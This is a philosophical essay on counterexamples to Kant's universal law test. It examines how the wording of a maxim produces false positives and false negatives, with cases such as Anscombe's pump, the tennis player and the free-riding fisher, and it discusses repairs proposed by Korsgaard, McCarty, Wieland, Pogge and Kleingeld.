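# Counterexamples to Kant's universal law test and the problem of describing maxims

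## The universal law test and why the wording of a maxim matters

Immanuel Kant thought that all moral duties rest on one command of reason, which he called the categorical imperative. Most advice about what to do depends on an aim. Someone who wants lenders to trust him next year ought to repay them this year, but the advice no longer applies if he stops caring about loans. Kant calls such advice hypothetical. A categorical command applies whatever the person wants. Kant formulates the command in several ways in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The first, which philosophers call the Formula of Universal Law, says that a person may act only on a maxim that he can at the same time will as a universal law. Kant then restates it in terms of nature, saying that a person must act as if his maxim were to become, through his will, a law of nature.

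Kant derives the formula from the idea of a command with no condition attached. Such a command cannot take its content from any particular aim, so it can require only that the maxim be fit to serve as a law. Kant's question is close to the everyday "What if everybody did that?" but narrower, because it concerns what a person could will without contradicting himself rather than what would turn out badly.

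A maxim is the principle a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives its form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. "When it rains, I will take the bus, in order to stay dry" is a maxim. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that the test requires the end. On her account, the formula tests whether the purpose is a sufficient reason for the act, so a maxim without the purpose leaves out the reason being tested. A maxim also records the situation as the agent sees it. Kant calls it a subjective principle and allows that a person's ignorance and inclinations help to shape it.

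### The false promise and the refusal to help

Kant's best-known example concerns a man who needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a definite date. He is thinking of making the promise anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, divides the test into four steps.

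First, the man states his maxim, which has three parts: when I believe I am short of money (circumstances), I will borrow and promise to repay, knowing that I never will (act), in order to get the money (end). Kant's wording leaves out the end, but the story makes it clear. Second, he turns the maxim into a law of nature, so that everyone who believes himself short of money always makes such a promise. Third, he tries to conceive of himself acting on his maxim in that world. He can't, because he needs a lender who will believe his promise, and no lender there would. People would know how borrowers behave, and Kant says that they would laugh at such a promise as "vain pretense". The maxim fails at this step, so the man never reaches the fourth, at which he would ask whether he could rationally will to act on his maxim in such a world.

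This failure is a contradiction in conception. Korsgaard argues that the contradiction arises only when the agent wills both his own use of a practice and a law under which that practice no longer exists. The maxim of lying to get money is not contradictory by itself, and people act on it every day. A world without promises is not contradictory either. Korsgaard is answering G. W. F. Hegel, who made this second point about a similar example of Kant's, in which a man considers keeping a deposit that he ought to return. Hegel objected that a system without deposits contradicts a system with deposits but does not contradict itself.

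John Stuart Mill objected that Kant had shown only that no one would choose the consequences of everyone lying. Korsgaard replies that getting a contradiction from bad consequences would require defining a rational being as someone who opposes them, which would build into reason the moral content that Kant hopes to derive from it.

Other maxims pass the third step but fail the fourth. Kant imagines a man whose life is going well and who sees others struggling with hardships he could easily relieve. He wishes them no harm and does not envy them, but he doesn't want to contribute. His maxim is roughly "When others are in need and I could help, I will not, in order to keep what I have for myself." If this were a law of nature, nobody would help anybody, and we can easily conceive of such a world. Kant even grants that the human race might get on better there than in a world where people talk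 about benevolence and cheat one another when they can. But he argues that the man cannot will such a world without a contradiction in the will, because the man may one day need the love and sympathy of others, and his own law would have deprived him of any hope of them.

This argument needs a premise that the first example did not. The lying borrower's maxim includes the purpose that universal lying would defeat, but the maxim of the man who refuses to help includes no such purpose. The argument assumes only that he will need help, and he could answer that he would rather go without it. Kant cannot let the verdict depend on the man's preferences, since he expects everyone to reach the same conclusions about duty. His defenders therefore look for ends that nobody can disown. The Stanford Encyclopedia points to Kant's claim that human beings will their own happiness by natural necessity. Korsgaard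 suggests the will's general effectiveness in pursuing its ends, together with its freedom to adopt new ones, and says that this is only a sketch. This seems to be the less secure of the two tests, and anyone who doubts that there are such ends will doubt its results.

A maxim that fails at the third step creates a perfect duty, meaning we must never act on it, while one that fails at the fourth creates an imperfect duty, in this case to help others sometimes, with room to choose when and how much.

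### Two readings of "contradiction"

Kant does not specify what sort of contradiction he means, and his text supports more than one reading. On the logical reading, universalizing the maxim makes the act impossible. Too many violations would end the practice of promising, so the man is imagining a world in which he makes a repayment promise and in which there is no such thing. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, the act no longer achieves its end. Perhaps the man can still utter the words, but they will not get him the money, so in willing the law he wills the defeat of his own purpose. A third reading, which H. J. Paton favoured, measures maxims against a system of natural purposes. Kant's remark that the law would make impossible "the promise and the end one might have in making it" fits the logical and practical readings equally well.

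Korsgaard's main argument for the practical reading rests on Kant's claim that whoever wills an end also wills, so far as he is rational, the indispensable means within his power. If that is right, willing an end while willing away the means is already a practical contradiction. The reading also covers both of Kant's tests with one idea. A contradiction in conception defeats the end in the maxim, and a contradiction in the will defeats an end that any rational agent must have. McCarty (2017), in *The Contradictions*, agrees that this unity is an advantage, but thinks that both readings fail for killing and other acts that need no social practice.

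Both readings give the same verdict on the false promise. The choice between them matters in harder cases. It also matters for how a maxim is worded, because on the practical reading the verdict depends on which end the maxim names. Korsgaard admits that with some acts a great deal depends on what one takes the purpose to be and "how it is described".

A test that sorts maxims into permissible and impermissible can produce false positives, which are wicked maxims that pass, and false negatives, which are harmless maxims that fail. Both labels assume that people can recognise wickedness and harmlessness without the test. A Kantian might reject that assumption, but Kant himself could not easily do so. Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, cites the passage in which Kant likens his principle to a compass and says that ordinary human reason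 already uses it as a norm of judgment and can tell good from evil with it in every case that comes up. If the test regularly disagreed with ordinary judgment, that would count against Kant on his own terms.

### The man at the pump

Many errors of both kinds come from the way the agent words the maxim, and a single act is enough to show how. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe describes a man who is pumping poisonous water into the supply of a house. He knows the water is poisonous and means to poison the people who live there. Anscombe invented the example for another purpose, to work out what makes an action intentional.

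Anscombe asked whether a man who is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing a water supply and poisoning a household is performing four actions or one, and she answered one. Pfeifer (1989) quotes her reasoning in *Actions and Other Events*: given the circumstances, moving his arm just is operating the pump, which just is replenishing the supply, which just is poisoning the household. Each is also a means to the next. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry shows how a series of "Why?" questions brings out these descriptions in order, since the answer to each question is often a further description of the same action. For example, he is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping to replenish the supply.

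Some philosophers of action reject Anscombe's count and say there are four actions. That would not help Kant much, because the man would then be doing three innocent things and one murderous thing with the same movement of his arm, and he would still have to know which to test.

Suppose that he tests the first description: "When I am at a pump, I will move my arm up and down, to work the handle." Everyone could act on that, so it passes. So do "I will operate the pump, to bring up water" and "When the tank is low, I will replenish it, to get water into the house." Then he tries "I will poison the people in this house, to be rid of them." Vaccarino Bremner (2022) uses the example against the formula in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*. She says that moving one's arm universalizes across all agents, while fatally poisoning the inhabitants leads to a contradiction. Her claim about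 poisoning needs more argument than she gives it there, since killing depends only on the laws of nature and would still be possible if everyone did it. But any usable moral test has to distinguish poisoning a household from moving an arm, and once it does, the man's act passes under some descriptions and fails under another.

His descriptions are true, since he is moving his arm to work the handle and replenishing the tank to get water into the house. Requiring a maxim to name an end does not rule them out, because his ends form a chain and he can name whichever one suits him.

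We can rule out some descriptions of an action because the agent doesn't know they apply. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page on the book, gives the case of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but may not know that it is Smith's plank. If he doesn't know, "sawing Smith's plank" is still true of what he does, but it could hardly belong to the principle he acts on. This doesn't rule out any of the four descriptions in the pump case, since the man there knows all of them. Anscombe also imagines a pumper who knows that the water will poison the household but says that he didn't care about that. In his case, it is much less clear whether the poisoning belongs in the maxim.

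The agent also cannot just add detail until the description is good enough. Vaccarino Bremner borrows a series of cases from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Causing someone pain is wrong, but it is not wrong as a statutory punishment for a recognised offence, and it is wrong again if the court convicted that person unjustly. Each added detail is true and reverses the moral verdict, and nothing in the series shows where to stop. Even an honest agent can face this problem. Vaccarino Bremner quotes Allen Wood's observation that a person can describe his intentions accurately in more or less detail and at higher or lower levels of generality.

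Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, called Kant's rule "useless" unless someone first stipulates which descriptions of an action are relevant. Writers on Kant know the difficulty as the problem of relevant descriptions. It runs as follows:

1. The universal law test applies to a maxim, and it reaches an act only through the maxim that the agent attaches to it.
2. A maxim describes the agent's circumstances, act and end.
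3. The same circumstances, act and end have many true descriptions.
4. Many different maxims therefore fit the same act.
5. Some of these maxims pass the test and others fail it.
6. The Formula of Universal Law does not determine which of them the agent should test.
7. So, unless something else determines it, the test gives no single verdict on the act.

A defender of Kant has two main replies to this argument. The first is that many maxims may fit what the man at the pump is doing, but the man is really acting on only one of them, and that is the one to test. Alternatively, the defender can concede that the formula does not determine which description to use and look for something else that does, perhaps the agent's moral training or a prior theory of which features of an act matter.

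## Harmless maxims that fail the test

Critics of Kant have found harmless maxims that fail the universal law test because the agent needs other people to play a different part, because he needs them to stay out of the way, or because his success would leave nothing more to do. McCarty (2015), in *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative*, also sorts the known examples into three categories and gives each its own method for wording or testing the maxim. He holds that these methods let harmless maxims pass while wicked ones still fail.

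### Helping the poor

The British idealist F. H. Bradley, developing an objection of Hegel's, considered the maxim "succour the poor". If everyone helped the poor, there would soon be no poor people left to help. Bradley concluded that the maxim is as inconsistent as theft, because it presupposes poverty and abolishes it, just as theft presupposes property and destroys it. If he was right, the test condemns charity along with theft and is useless as a test of morality. He said much the same about loving one's enemies.

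In full, the maxim is something like "When people are poor and I have money to spare, I will give them some, to relieve their need." If this were a law of nature, everyone with spare money would give to the poor. If that ended poverty, the agent would have to conceive of himself giving to the poor in a world with no poor people.

Korsgaard answers Bradley on both readings of "contradiction". On the logical reading, she says that he has misstated the maxim. The policy is to help those who need it, and a person can hold that policy where nobody needs help. In that case the policy "merely gives one nothing to do". On the practical reading, she points out that the giver's end is to relieve the poor. A world without poverty would achieve that end better than his own donations could.

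I think this answers Bradley, but only for a giver who aims to relieve poverty. Suppose a rich man gives to the poor to stand out as generous. If everyone gave, giving would not make anyone stand out, so universalizing his maxim defeats his purpose and it fails on the practical reading. We may think less of him, but few people would say that he must not give. A Kantian could answer that his donation merely lacks moral worth, but the test forbids acting on any maxim that fails.

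### Buying trains and never selling them

Onora O'Neill gives the example "I will buy clockwork trains and never sell them" in *Acting on Principle* (1975). A collector might act on this maxim to build up a collection. If it were a law of nature, everyone would buy trains and nobody would sell any. But nobody can buy a train unless someone sells it. The collector could neither buy trains nor build his collection, so the maxim fails on both readings.

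Many ordinary ways of life have the same structure. A scholar eats food that other people grow, and if everyone became a scholar, he would starve. *Kantian Free Riding* (Wieland 2024) reports Derek Parfit's joke that if we all adopted certain maxims of this sort, we would end up as childless, underemployed Icelandic dentists with nothing to eat.

McCarty answers by testing the collector's two acts separately. Everyone could buy clockwork trains, and everyone could refrain from selling them. Each act passes, so he concludes that the collector may do both. This step relies on the principle that if a person may do one thing and may do another, he may do both, which *On the Expressive Limits of Kant's Universalizability Tests* calls permission agglomeration. McCarty defends it by comparing permissibility with possibility, and notes that Kant often calls permissible acts "morally possible". Two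 possible states of affairs are normally possible together, though not always. A man can be alive or dead, for example, but not both. McCarty thinks that permissible acts have similar exceptions. If a dealer sells the collector a train only on condition that he later resells it, the collector may not buy it and keep it, because he would be breaking a promise.

It is hard to say when a maxim should be split. Kant's lying borrower could split his too. Everyone could borrow money on a promise to repay, and everyone could keep the money they have, so both parts seem to pass the test, and only the combination is wrong. McCarty can reply that the promise connects the borrower's two acts, as it does the dealer's, so we must test them together. But then we would need to know which connections between acts matter morally before running the test, and we cannot learn that from the formula.

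O'Neill's answer is to test each maxim together with its contrary. Two maxims are contraries if the corresponding universal laws could not both hold. One contrary of the collector's maxim is "I will sell clockwork trains and never buy them", which also fails, since sellers need buyers. When a maxim and its contrary both fail, O'Neill counts both as permissible. Kahn reports in *Positive Duties, Kant’s Universalizability Tests, and Contradictions* that O'Neill admits this goes beyond Kant, who would not have accepted that a maxim could fail and still be permissible. Her reason for the change is that the test would otherwise forbid maxims like the collector's. I think this concedes the counterexample and amends the test to fit it.

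Kahn argues that the amended test contradicts itself. He imagines four maxims, each of adding one thing to a vegan diet: an occasional human child, human adult, mealworm or termite. He counts any two of these as contraries. The maxims of eating children and eating adults both fail, so by O'Neill's rule both are permissible. But if we pair the maxim of eating children with the maxim of eating mealworms, the first fails and the second passes, so her rule makes the second obligatory and the first forbidden, which means that eating children is both permissible and forbidden.

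Every maxim has many contraries, and to avoid this problem Kahn considers allowing each maxim only one, its plain denial. The denial of the collector's maxim is "I will sell clockwork trains or never buy them." Everyone could follow that, so it passes, and O'Neill's rule again produces a false negative by forbidding the collector to keep his trains.

### Savings and tennis

McCarty's example of a false negative is "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th." Banks lend out most of their deposits, so if every depositor asked for everything on the same day, the banks could not pay. The agent would not get his savings, although there is nothing wrong with emptying an account on a day that suits him.

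A better-known example, in Wieland's wording, is the maxim "To avoid waiting for an empty court, I will play tennis on Sunday morning." Wieland credits it to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, and Barbara Herman discusses it in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993). The player has noticed that on Sunday mornings other people are at church, in bed or having a long breakfast. If everyone who wanted to avoid waiting came then, the courts would be full and she would have to wait. Herman adds that she herself drives to school by the roads other people avoid, and goes to the cinema at six because the crowds come at eight.

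One of McCarty's repairs is to describe the act more fully. Tennis clubs have rules for busy days, so the player really intends to play or wait her turn, and she could do that even if the whole town turned up. This removes the contradiction on the logical reading but, as Wieland points out, not on the practical reading, because her purpose was to avoid waiting.

The case is therefore most awkward for Korsgaard, who says that the test forbids exactly those actions "whose efficacy in achieving their purposes depends upon their being exceptional". Allen Wood called this obviously mistaken, since many innocent actions work only because other people choose not to do the same. He seems to be right about the tennis player, at least. Korsgaard admits that the test copes badly with killing out of hatred or despair, and says that Kant did not mainly have such cases in mind. But she cannot set the tennis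 player aside as an oddity, because people plan around crowds every day.

The more promising repair is to add a condition to the maxim. McCarty's example is "If I turn one hundred, I will buy a red sports car." When we universalize it, we imagine only people who reach a hundred buying the car. Shelly Kagan, whom Wieland also cites, adds conditions to a maxim about having lunch at a pizza restaurant in Naples. The diner will go only if he wants pizza, he is nearby and the restaurant has room, so universalizing the maxim doesn't mean billions of people going to the same restaurant.

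The tennis player can add "so long as few others do" to her maxim of playing on Sunday morning. If everyone followed that maxim, people would spread their games over the week and she would get a court without waiting. The saver can add "so long as the bank can pay everyone who asks that day". Neither is cheating by adding the clause. The player, for example, really would choose another time if Sunday mornings became busy.

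Michael Cholbi goes further and removes Sunday from the maxim, leaving "I will play when the courts are available and my schedule permits." He relies on a rule that a maxim should include a detail only if changing it would change what the agent does. If the courts were empty on Saturdays instead, she would play on Saturdays, so the day is irrelevant.

Competitions need a different treatment. Not everyone who acts on "To get the prize, I will finish first" can succeed. McCarty moves the comparison with others from the act to the purpose, so the maxim becomes "To finish first, I will run as hard as I can." Everyone can do that, and any one of them might still win.

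### The free rider's clause

If adding "so long as few others do it" lets the tennis player's maxim pass the test, it may also let through maxims that should fail. Wieland describes a thousand fishers who agree to clean a polluted lake because the pollution threatens their catch. One of them reasons that his own work will make no difference. If enough others clean, the lake will recover without him, and if too few do, the fish will die whatever he does. He decides to stay at home, on the maxim "To enjoy my life, I will not help to clean the lake." This maxim fails the test, as it should, because if everyone acted on it the fish would die and he would lose the living his enjoyment depends on.

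Suppose the free rider adds "so long as enough others clean it" to his maxim, and six hundred cleaners are enough. In a world where everyone follows this law, six hundred fishers could clean while four hundred stay at home. Each of the four hundred sees six hundred others at work, so his maxim allows him to stay at home, but each of the six hundred sees only 599 others, so his maxim doesn't allow him to. The arrangement is stable, the fish survive and the free rider can spend his weekend at home. Wieland agrees that this maxim passes the test and that it shouldn't.

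A tax evader can use the same clause: "To keep my money, I will evade my taxes, so long as enough others pay to keep public services running." Even Kant's lying borrower can use it, if he resolves to make false promises only while they are rare enough that lenders still believe borrowers. If everyone adopted his maxim, most promises would still be honest, and he would get his loan. If the clause is legitimate, the test no longer condemns the lying promise, which is the example Kant's defenders handle best.

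McCarty denies that his repairs have this effect, but he speaks of adding "appropriate" conditional clauses, and much depends on which clauses count as appropriate. According to Wieland, he thinks that false negatives become correct passes once the maxim mentions the background policies or agreements it presupposes. He might therefore say that the tennis player relies on an arrangement that her club accepts, while the fisher is breaking an agreement that he made. This difference is real and probably explains why we judge them differently, but the universal law test doesn't detect it. The fisher can mention the agreement in his maxim ("I will break my agreement to clean, so long as enough others keep theirs") and still pass.

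Wood's objection to Korsgaard also applies here. He argues that any moral complaint about free riding assumes a duty that everyone is already supposed to obey. If we must know the fisher's duty before we can decide whether his clause is appropriate, we have not learned his duty from the test. We can't dismiss the clause as insincere either, since a fisher who lives off the lake might well help clean it if his help were needed. So McCarty's claim fails for clauses about how many others are doing the same thing, which are the clauses the tennis player and the saver need.

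Cholbi's rule about relevant details also lets wicked maxims pass. Wieland applies it to a man who takes a slave in order to avoid working. The man presumably wouldn't do this if others would enslave him in return, so under the rule he must add "when others would not enslave me" to his maxim, which then passes. He presumably also wouldn't keep a slave if he could avoid work some other way, so under the rule he must leave out any mention of the slave. His maxim becomes one of using smart strategies to avoid work. Everyone could follow that, some by keeping slaves and others by hiring employees or buying lottery tickets.

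Wieland also considers a stricter rule, that a maxim may mention other people's conduct only if this helps to explain how the agent achieves his purpose. This rule excludes the slaveholder's clause, because other people's failure to enslave him is not his method of avoiding work. But it allows the fisher's clause, because he gets both a clean lake and a free weekend through the others doing the cleaning.

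### What other people want

Wieland's own solution is to make the maxim depend on what other people prefer, rather than on what they do. His tennis player will play on Sunday morning unless too many others also prefer to play then. His free rider refuses to help clean the lake, whether or not the other fishers would also prefer to skip it. If everyone follows the player's maxim, the courts stay usable, but if everyone follows the free rider's, the lake stays dirty. The free rider can't easily adopt the player's condition, because nearly all the fishers would rather have the weekend off. If they enjoyed the work and competed to collect the most plastic, Wieland would let him stay at home.

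The proposal has some surprising results. If a woman would play on Sunday morning whatever anyone else wanted, and she happens to find the courts empty, Wieland says she still acts wrongly, because she is indifferent to other people. Many readers will think that too severe when she has inconvenienced nobody, and their complaint is close to Parfit's about mixed maxims.

Preferences can also be a poor guide to fairness. Wieland imagines a husband who leaves the housework to his wife "only if she prefers to do it". She may prefer it only because she has adapted to an unjust marriage. Wieland replies that the husband must find out what she really prefers, perhaps by doing his share for some months and then asking her.

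I think a more basic problem is that the fisher can still propose the maxim "I will not clean the lake, so long as enough others do, whatever they would prefer." Six hundred people still clean, and the maxim still passes. Wieland has to insist that the condition be about what others prefer, not what they do. He says he took inspiration for his account from Pauline Kleingeld's reading of Kant's Formula of Humanity, the principle that we must always treat persons as ends and never merely as means. On her reading, I avoid using someone merely as a means only if I make my use of him depend on his consent. That is a good reason to care about what the other fishers want, but it comes from the Formula of Humanity, not from the universal law test.

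Thomas Pogge keeps the maxim as it is and changes how we universalize it. He asks us to imagine a world in which everyone feels morally free to act on the maxim, and those inclined to act on it do so. Most people would still spend Sunday morning in bed or at church, so the tennis player's maxim passes without an added clause. The saver's maxim should pass too, since few people want to empty their accounts on April 15, and so should the train collector's, since shopkeepers would still want to sell trains. The fisher's original maxim fails because nearly everyone who felt free to skip the cleaning would skip it.

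Pogge's change would not by itself stop the fisher from adding his clause. But the harmless maxims would no longer need such a clause to pass the test, so a Kantian who accepted the change could reject all clauses about how many others are acting on the same maxim. I think this is the best of the repairs.

However, it makes the verdict depend on what people would do in a world very unlike ours. To test the slaveholder's maxim, we have to ask how many people would take slaves if they saw nothing wrong with it. Wieland doubts that we could know, and cites Samuel Kerstein's point that people might still decline for reasons unrelated to morality. If so few people wanted slaves that the slaveholder was in no danger of being enslaved, his maxim would pass.

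## Wicked maxims that pass the test

The free-riding fisher's maxim passes the test because it includes a clause about what the other fishers are doing. Other wicked maxims pass without such a clause. An agent can add so many names and dates to his maxim that hardly anyone else could act on it. Another can use violence, which works however many people use it. Some maxims do harm only while other people are not following them, so the harm disappears in the world Kant asks us to imagine, where everyone follows them.

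### Names, dates and red hair

A rigged maxim is one that an agent has added details to so that it passes the test. In an example from Allen Wood's *Kant's Ethical Thought* (1999), a man who needs money resolves to make a lying promise to Hildreth Milton Flitcraft on Tuesday, August 21. If people lied only to Flitcraft, and only on that Tuesday, other lenders would still trust borrowers. So it seems the man could will his maxim as a law and still get his loan.

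McCarty replies that Flitcraft would not lend him anything. If the maxim is a universal law, it is everyone's maxim, so everyone knows about it, including Flitcraft, who will be as wary of lending on that date as the man is keen to borrow. This reply assumes that the law is public knowledge, and there is good evidence that Kant assumed this too. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, cites notes from Kant's lectures on natural law, where he reasons that if promise-breaking were a universal law, each person would know that he breaks his promises and that others know it. She adds that trust would therefore fail at once, without lenders having to learn from years of bad debts. The immediate loss of trust matters in this case because one day of lies to one man could never wear down the practice of promising.

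McCarty's reply works against any maxim whose success depends on the victim's ignorance, but it is much weaker where force is enough. Suppose Flitcraft is old and bedridden, and the man resolves to walk into his room at noon on August 21 and take the money from his drawer. Flitcraft knows the law and lies there waiting, but he cannot stop a stronger man. He could have hired a guard to stop the robber, but only if he could afford one. The robber also faces the problem that if everyone who needs money turns up at noon, only the first to arrive will find any. He can avoid the crowd by adding details to his maxim that nobody else satisfies.

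In his 2007 reader's guide to the *Groundwork*, Paul Guyer describes an agent who resolves that if he has red hair and his name is Ignatz MacGillicuddy, he will rob any bank northeast of his house that is open at five o'clock on a Thursday. Very few people could ever act on this maxim, so the banking system would survive if they all did. It would make little difference if bankers knew about the maxim, because a cashier would still hand over the money if MacGillicuddy had a gun.

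McCarty therefore answers this example differently. A condition in a maxim specifies when the agent would act and when he would not. MacGillicuddy is always MacGillicuddy, so the condition that he be MacGillicuddy is as empty as "if a = a", and McCarty concludes that a genuine maxim cannot include it. Without the name and the hair, everyone would rob banks northeast of home at five on Thursdays under the resulting law. Every bank is northeast of somebody's house, so banks would presumably start closing early on Thursdays, and MacGillicuddy could not carry out his plan.

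This is a good reply to a maxim that names its agent, but it is less convincing about the red hair. MacGillicuddy's hair will go grey one day, so he could fail to meet the condition "if I have red hair". He would surely go on robbing banks, but saying so appeals to what he is really resolved to do, as those who demand a sincere maxim would. The reply also fails to remove details that single out the occasion or the victim. Flitcraft's robber can resolve, without mentioning himself or Flitcraft, to rob any bedridden man whose nurse has gone out for bread and whose clock has stopped at ten to four. These conditions are usually false, so they are not idle in McCarty's sense, and they are true together so rarely that a universal law of robbing on such occasions would disturb almost nobody. Parfit's wallet thief relies on similarly specific conditions.

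### Killing

Violent maxims can pass the test even when they aren't specially worded to pass it. The philosopher Paul Dietrichson imagined a woman who resolves to do all she can to kill any baby she bears that weighs less than six pounds, and pointed out that we can conceive of every mother doing this. Korsgaard objects to the wording, because a maxim must include the agent's reason and a baby's weight is not by itself a reason for killing it. She substitutes a maxim of killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep, but recognises that the problem remains because every mother could do that too.

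Korsgaard explains the difficulty by distinguishing conventional actions, such as promising, which need a social practice, from natural actions, such as killing, which need only the laws of nature. Killing stays possible however many people do it, so both mothers' maxims pass the test on the logical reading.

Dietrichson answered that we can conceive of such a world but cannot will it. Korsgaard thinks this puts the duty not to kill children in the wrong class. A contradiction in the will creates a duty to care about some end, such as other people's welfare. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant holds that nobody may enforce duties of that kind, because the law cannot make a person hold an end. But the state may stop mothers from killing their children. Korsgaard therefore wants these maxims to fail as contradictions in conception.

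On her practical reading, a maxim fails in that way if universalizing it defeats the purpose it contains. She tests this on a case she calls silly, in which you are second in line for a job and are considering murdering the person who is first. If your purpose is just to have your rival dead, everyone could do the same and your rival would still be dead. But your purpose is to secure the job, and in a world where murder is the standard way of getting jobs, the next person who wants yours will murder you.

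Korsgaard argues that she can appeal to staying alive, though the maxim does not mention it, because being alive is a necessary condition of having the job. She agrees that it would be bad to bring in a second purpose, since the verdict would then depend on what else each agent happened to want.

Korsgaard argues that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it. She draws on Mill, who argued that nothing beyond the pleasure of the moment would be worth much to us if anyone stronger could take it away. If everyone used violence to get what they wanted, nobody would be secure in anything, so the violent agent would defeat his own purpose. Korsgaard also argues that killing a rival can get someone a job only while employers choose candidates by some other method. If candidates regularly killed their rivals, employers would end up with poor staff and would change the procedure,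 perhaps by keeping the candidates' names secret.

In *Korsgaard on Mill, Kant, Griffith, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime*, Korsgaard applies the argument to the student in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* who kills an old pawnbroker. Suppose his maxim is to kill harmful people to make everyone happier. If everyone acted on it, people would live in fear of being judged harmful, and they would be less happy.

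Whether a maxim of killing passes the test depends a good deal on the end it names. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, considers a maxim of using a few people, without their consent, to save a larger number. Someone acting on it would push a heavy man off a bridge in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, or, as a surgeon, discreetly kill a passer-by for his organs. Kleingeld argues that universalizing this maxim would serve the agent's purpose, because more people would live. The surgeon may be a poor example, since people would keep away from hospitals if they knew surgeons acted this way, but pushing a man off a bridge does not depend on anyone's ignorance. Korsgaard can say that general fear would defeat the agent's purpose if he pushes the man to make people happier, but not if he does it to save more lives.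 The Formula of Humanity plainly forbids both.

The security argument also has trouble with simpler killings. In *A Contradiction of the Right Kind*, Kleingeld (2018) doubts that a murderer's purpose always includes secure possession of something. Even if it does, the argument doesn't seem to rule out Korsgaard's example of a tired mother who kills children that cry more than average so that she can sleep. If every mother did this, she could still sleep safely, because the others would kill only children. One could answer that a law of nature would already have held when she was a baby, but her own mother would have killed her only if she cried more than average.

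The security argument does not rule out killing for revenge or out of hatred, and Korsgaard admits that her test handles such cases badly. The avenger wants his enemy dead and does not need to keep anything afterwards, so insecurity cannot defeat his purpose. She leaves these cases to the Formula of Humanity and excuses the gap on the ground that few people are tempted to commit such crimes. Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, calls this clearly inadequate, given that Kant was looking for the supreme principle of morality. He seems to be right, since such a principle should rule out even rare kinds of murder.

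*Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics* argues that even if Korsgaard's test caught every murderer, it may give the wrong reason for condemning them. Her test looks for acts that work only because other people refrain from them. This is a sensible way to find cheats, but the wrong in killing someone does not seem to be that it is unfair to the people who refrain from killing. The paper starts instead from Kant's later discussion of suicide, where he objects that people who kill or maim themselves destroy the bodily powers on which their rational agency depends, and extends this objection to killing others. This is a more believable account of what the murderer does wrong, but we can see that he has failed to respect those powers without asking what would happen if everyone killed.

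### Willing two things at once

Kleingeld tries to condemn violent maxims with the universal law test alone. Kant's formula requires a maxim that the agent can *at the same time* will as a universal law. Most interpreters leave out "at the same time" when they state the requirement, but Kleingeld thinks the phrase is essential. On her reading, the agent must be able to will that he act on the maxim himself while also willing that it be a universal law. Any contradiction is between these two volitions.

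Her simplest illustration is a nonmoral one about eating chocolate. If I will that I eat chocolate and also that nobody does, I contradict myself, since "nobody" includes me. Kant's lying borrower contradicts himself in the same way, since under his law nobody, including him, could get money by a false promise.

Immoral people do not usually contradict themselves like this in practice, because they will one maxim for themselves and a different one for everybody else. In a reply to the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann, Kleingeld says that the contradiction emerges only when the agent tests his maxim in moral reflection.

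Killing needs a further premise, which Kleingeld added in 2023. Like Korsgaard, she relies on Kant's claim that a rational person who wills an end also wills the means. People cannot predict what ends they will have later, so a rational person wills, in general, the means to whatever ends he may come to have. We can set out her argument about a man who kills from hatred as follows:

1. He wills the means to his present and possible future ends.
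2. He cannot pursue any ends if he is dead.
3. To will his maxim as a universal law is to will that others kill him if they hate him.
4. So he cannot will the law without contradicting what he already wills.

On Kleingeld's reading, it makes no difference that the avenger would get his revenge in a world where his maxim was a universal law. His maxim therefore fails the test on her reading, though it passes on Korsgaard's. Kleingeld says the same of the agent who kills a few people to save more.

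These maxims fail as contradictions in the will. Barbara Herman considered one such maxim, convenience killing, which is to kill whenever that is necessary to get what I want. Like the maxim of never helping anyone, it fails only at the second stage of the test. Kant allows that we may sometimes not help, so Herman saw a problem about whether we may also sometimes kill.

Kleingeld answers that Kant's latitude applies only to acting on maxims that pass the test. She imagines a medical student, Immanuela, who is committed to helping people but spends a week in a remote place studying for her exams and helps nobody. Her brother Vic also spends the week studying and helps nobody, but his principles are never to help and to kill when it suits him. If an injured hiker knocked on the door, Immanuela would look after her. Vic would ignore her, or kill her if the knocking bothered him. Immanuela does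 nothing wrong that week, because she is limiting one duty by another, but Vic is never permitted to act on either of his principles.

That removes the supposed permission to kill occasionally. It does not explain why the state may punish Vic for killing the hiker but not for lacking a principle of helping people. Korsgaard wanted murder to fail at the first stage because of this difference.

Critics have also questioned how far Kleingeld has moved from Korsgaard. Kleingeld originally saw it as an advantage of her interpretation that it didn't assume any essential purposes of the will. Walschots (2023) argues in *The Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation of Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that it must assume at least one, happiness. Kleingeld replies that willing the means to one's ends is not a further purpose, because it is already part of willing any end. That is fair, but it is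 hard to distinguish from Korsgaard's own example of an essential purpose, the will's general effectiveness in pursuing its ends. Timmons objects that Kleingeld's argument against the man who refuses to help looks like the Golden Rule. She denies this because the Golden Rule depends on how a person would like others to treat him. Her argument doesn't, since even a man who would enjoy a life of feuds wills the means to his ends.

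The third step of the argument about hatred is harder to defend, because it also seems to rule out maxims that most people consider permissible. One example is the maxim "I will kill an attacker when I cannot save my life in any other way." To will this as a universal law is to will that others kill me if I attack them, so by the same reasoning the maxim should fail. Kleingeld could answer that I can avoid being killed by not attacking anyone. That sounds right, but then the verdict depends on whether the conditions in the maxim might come to apply to me through no choice of mine, and the agent writes those conditions.

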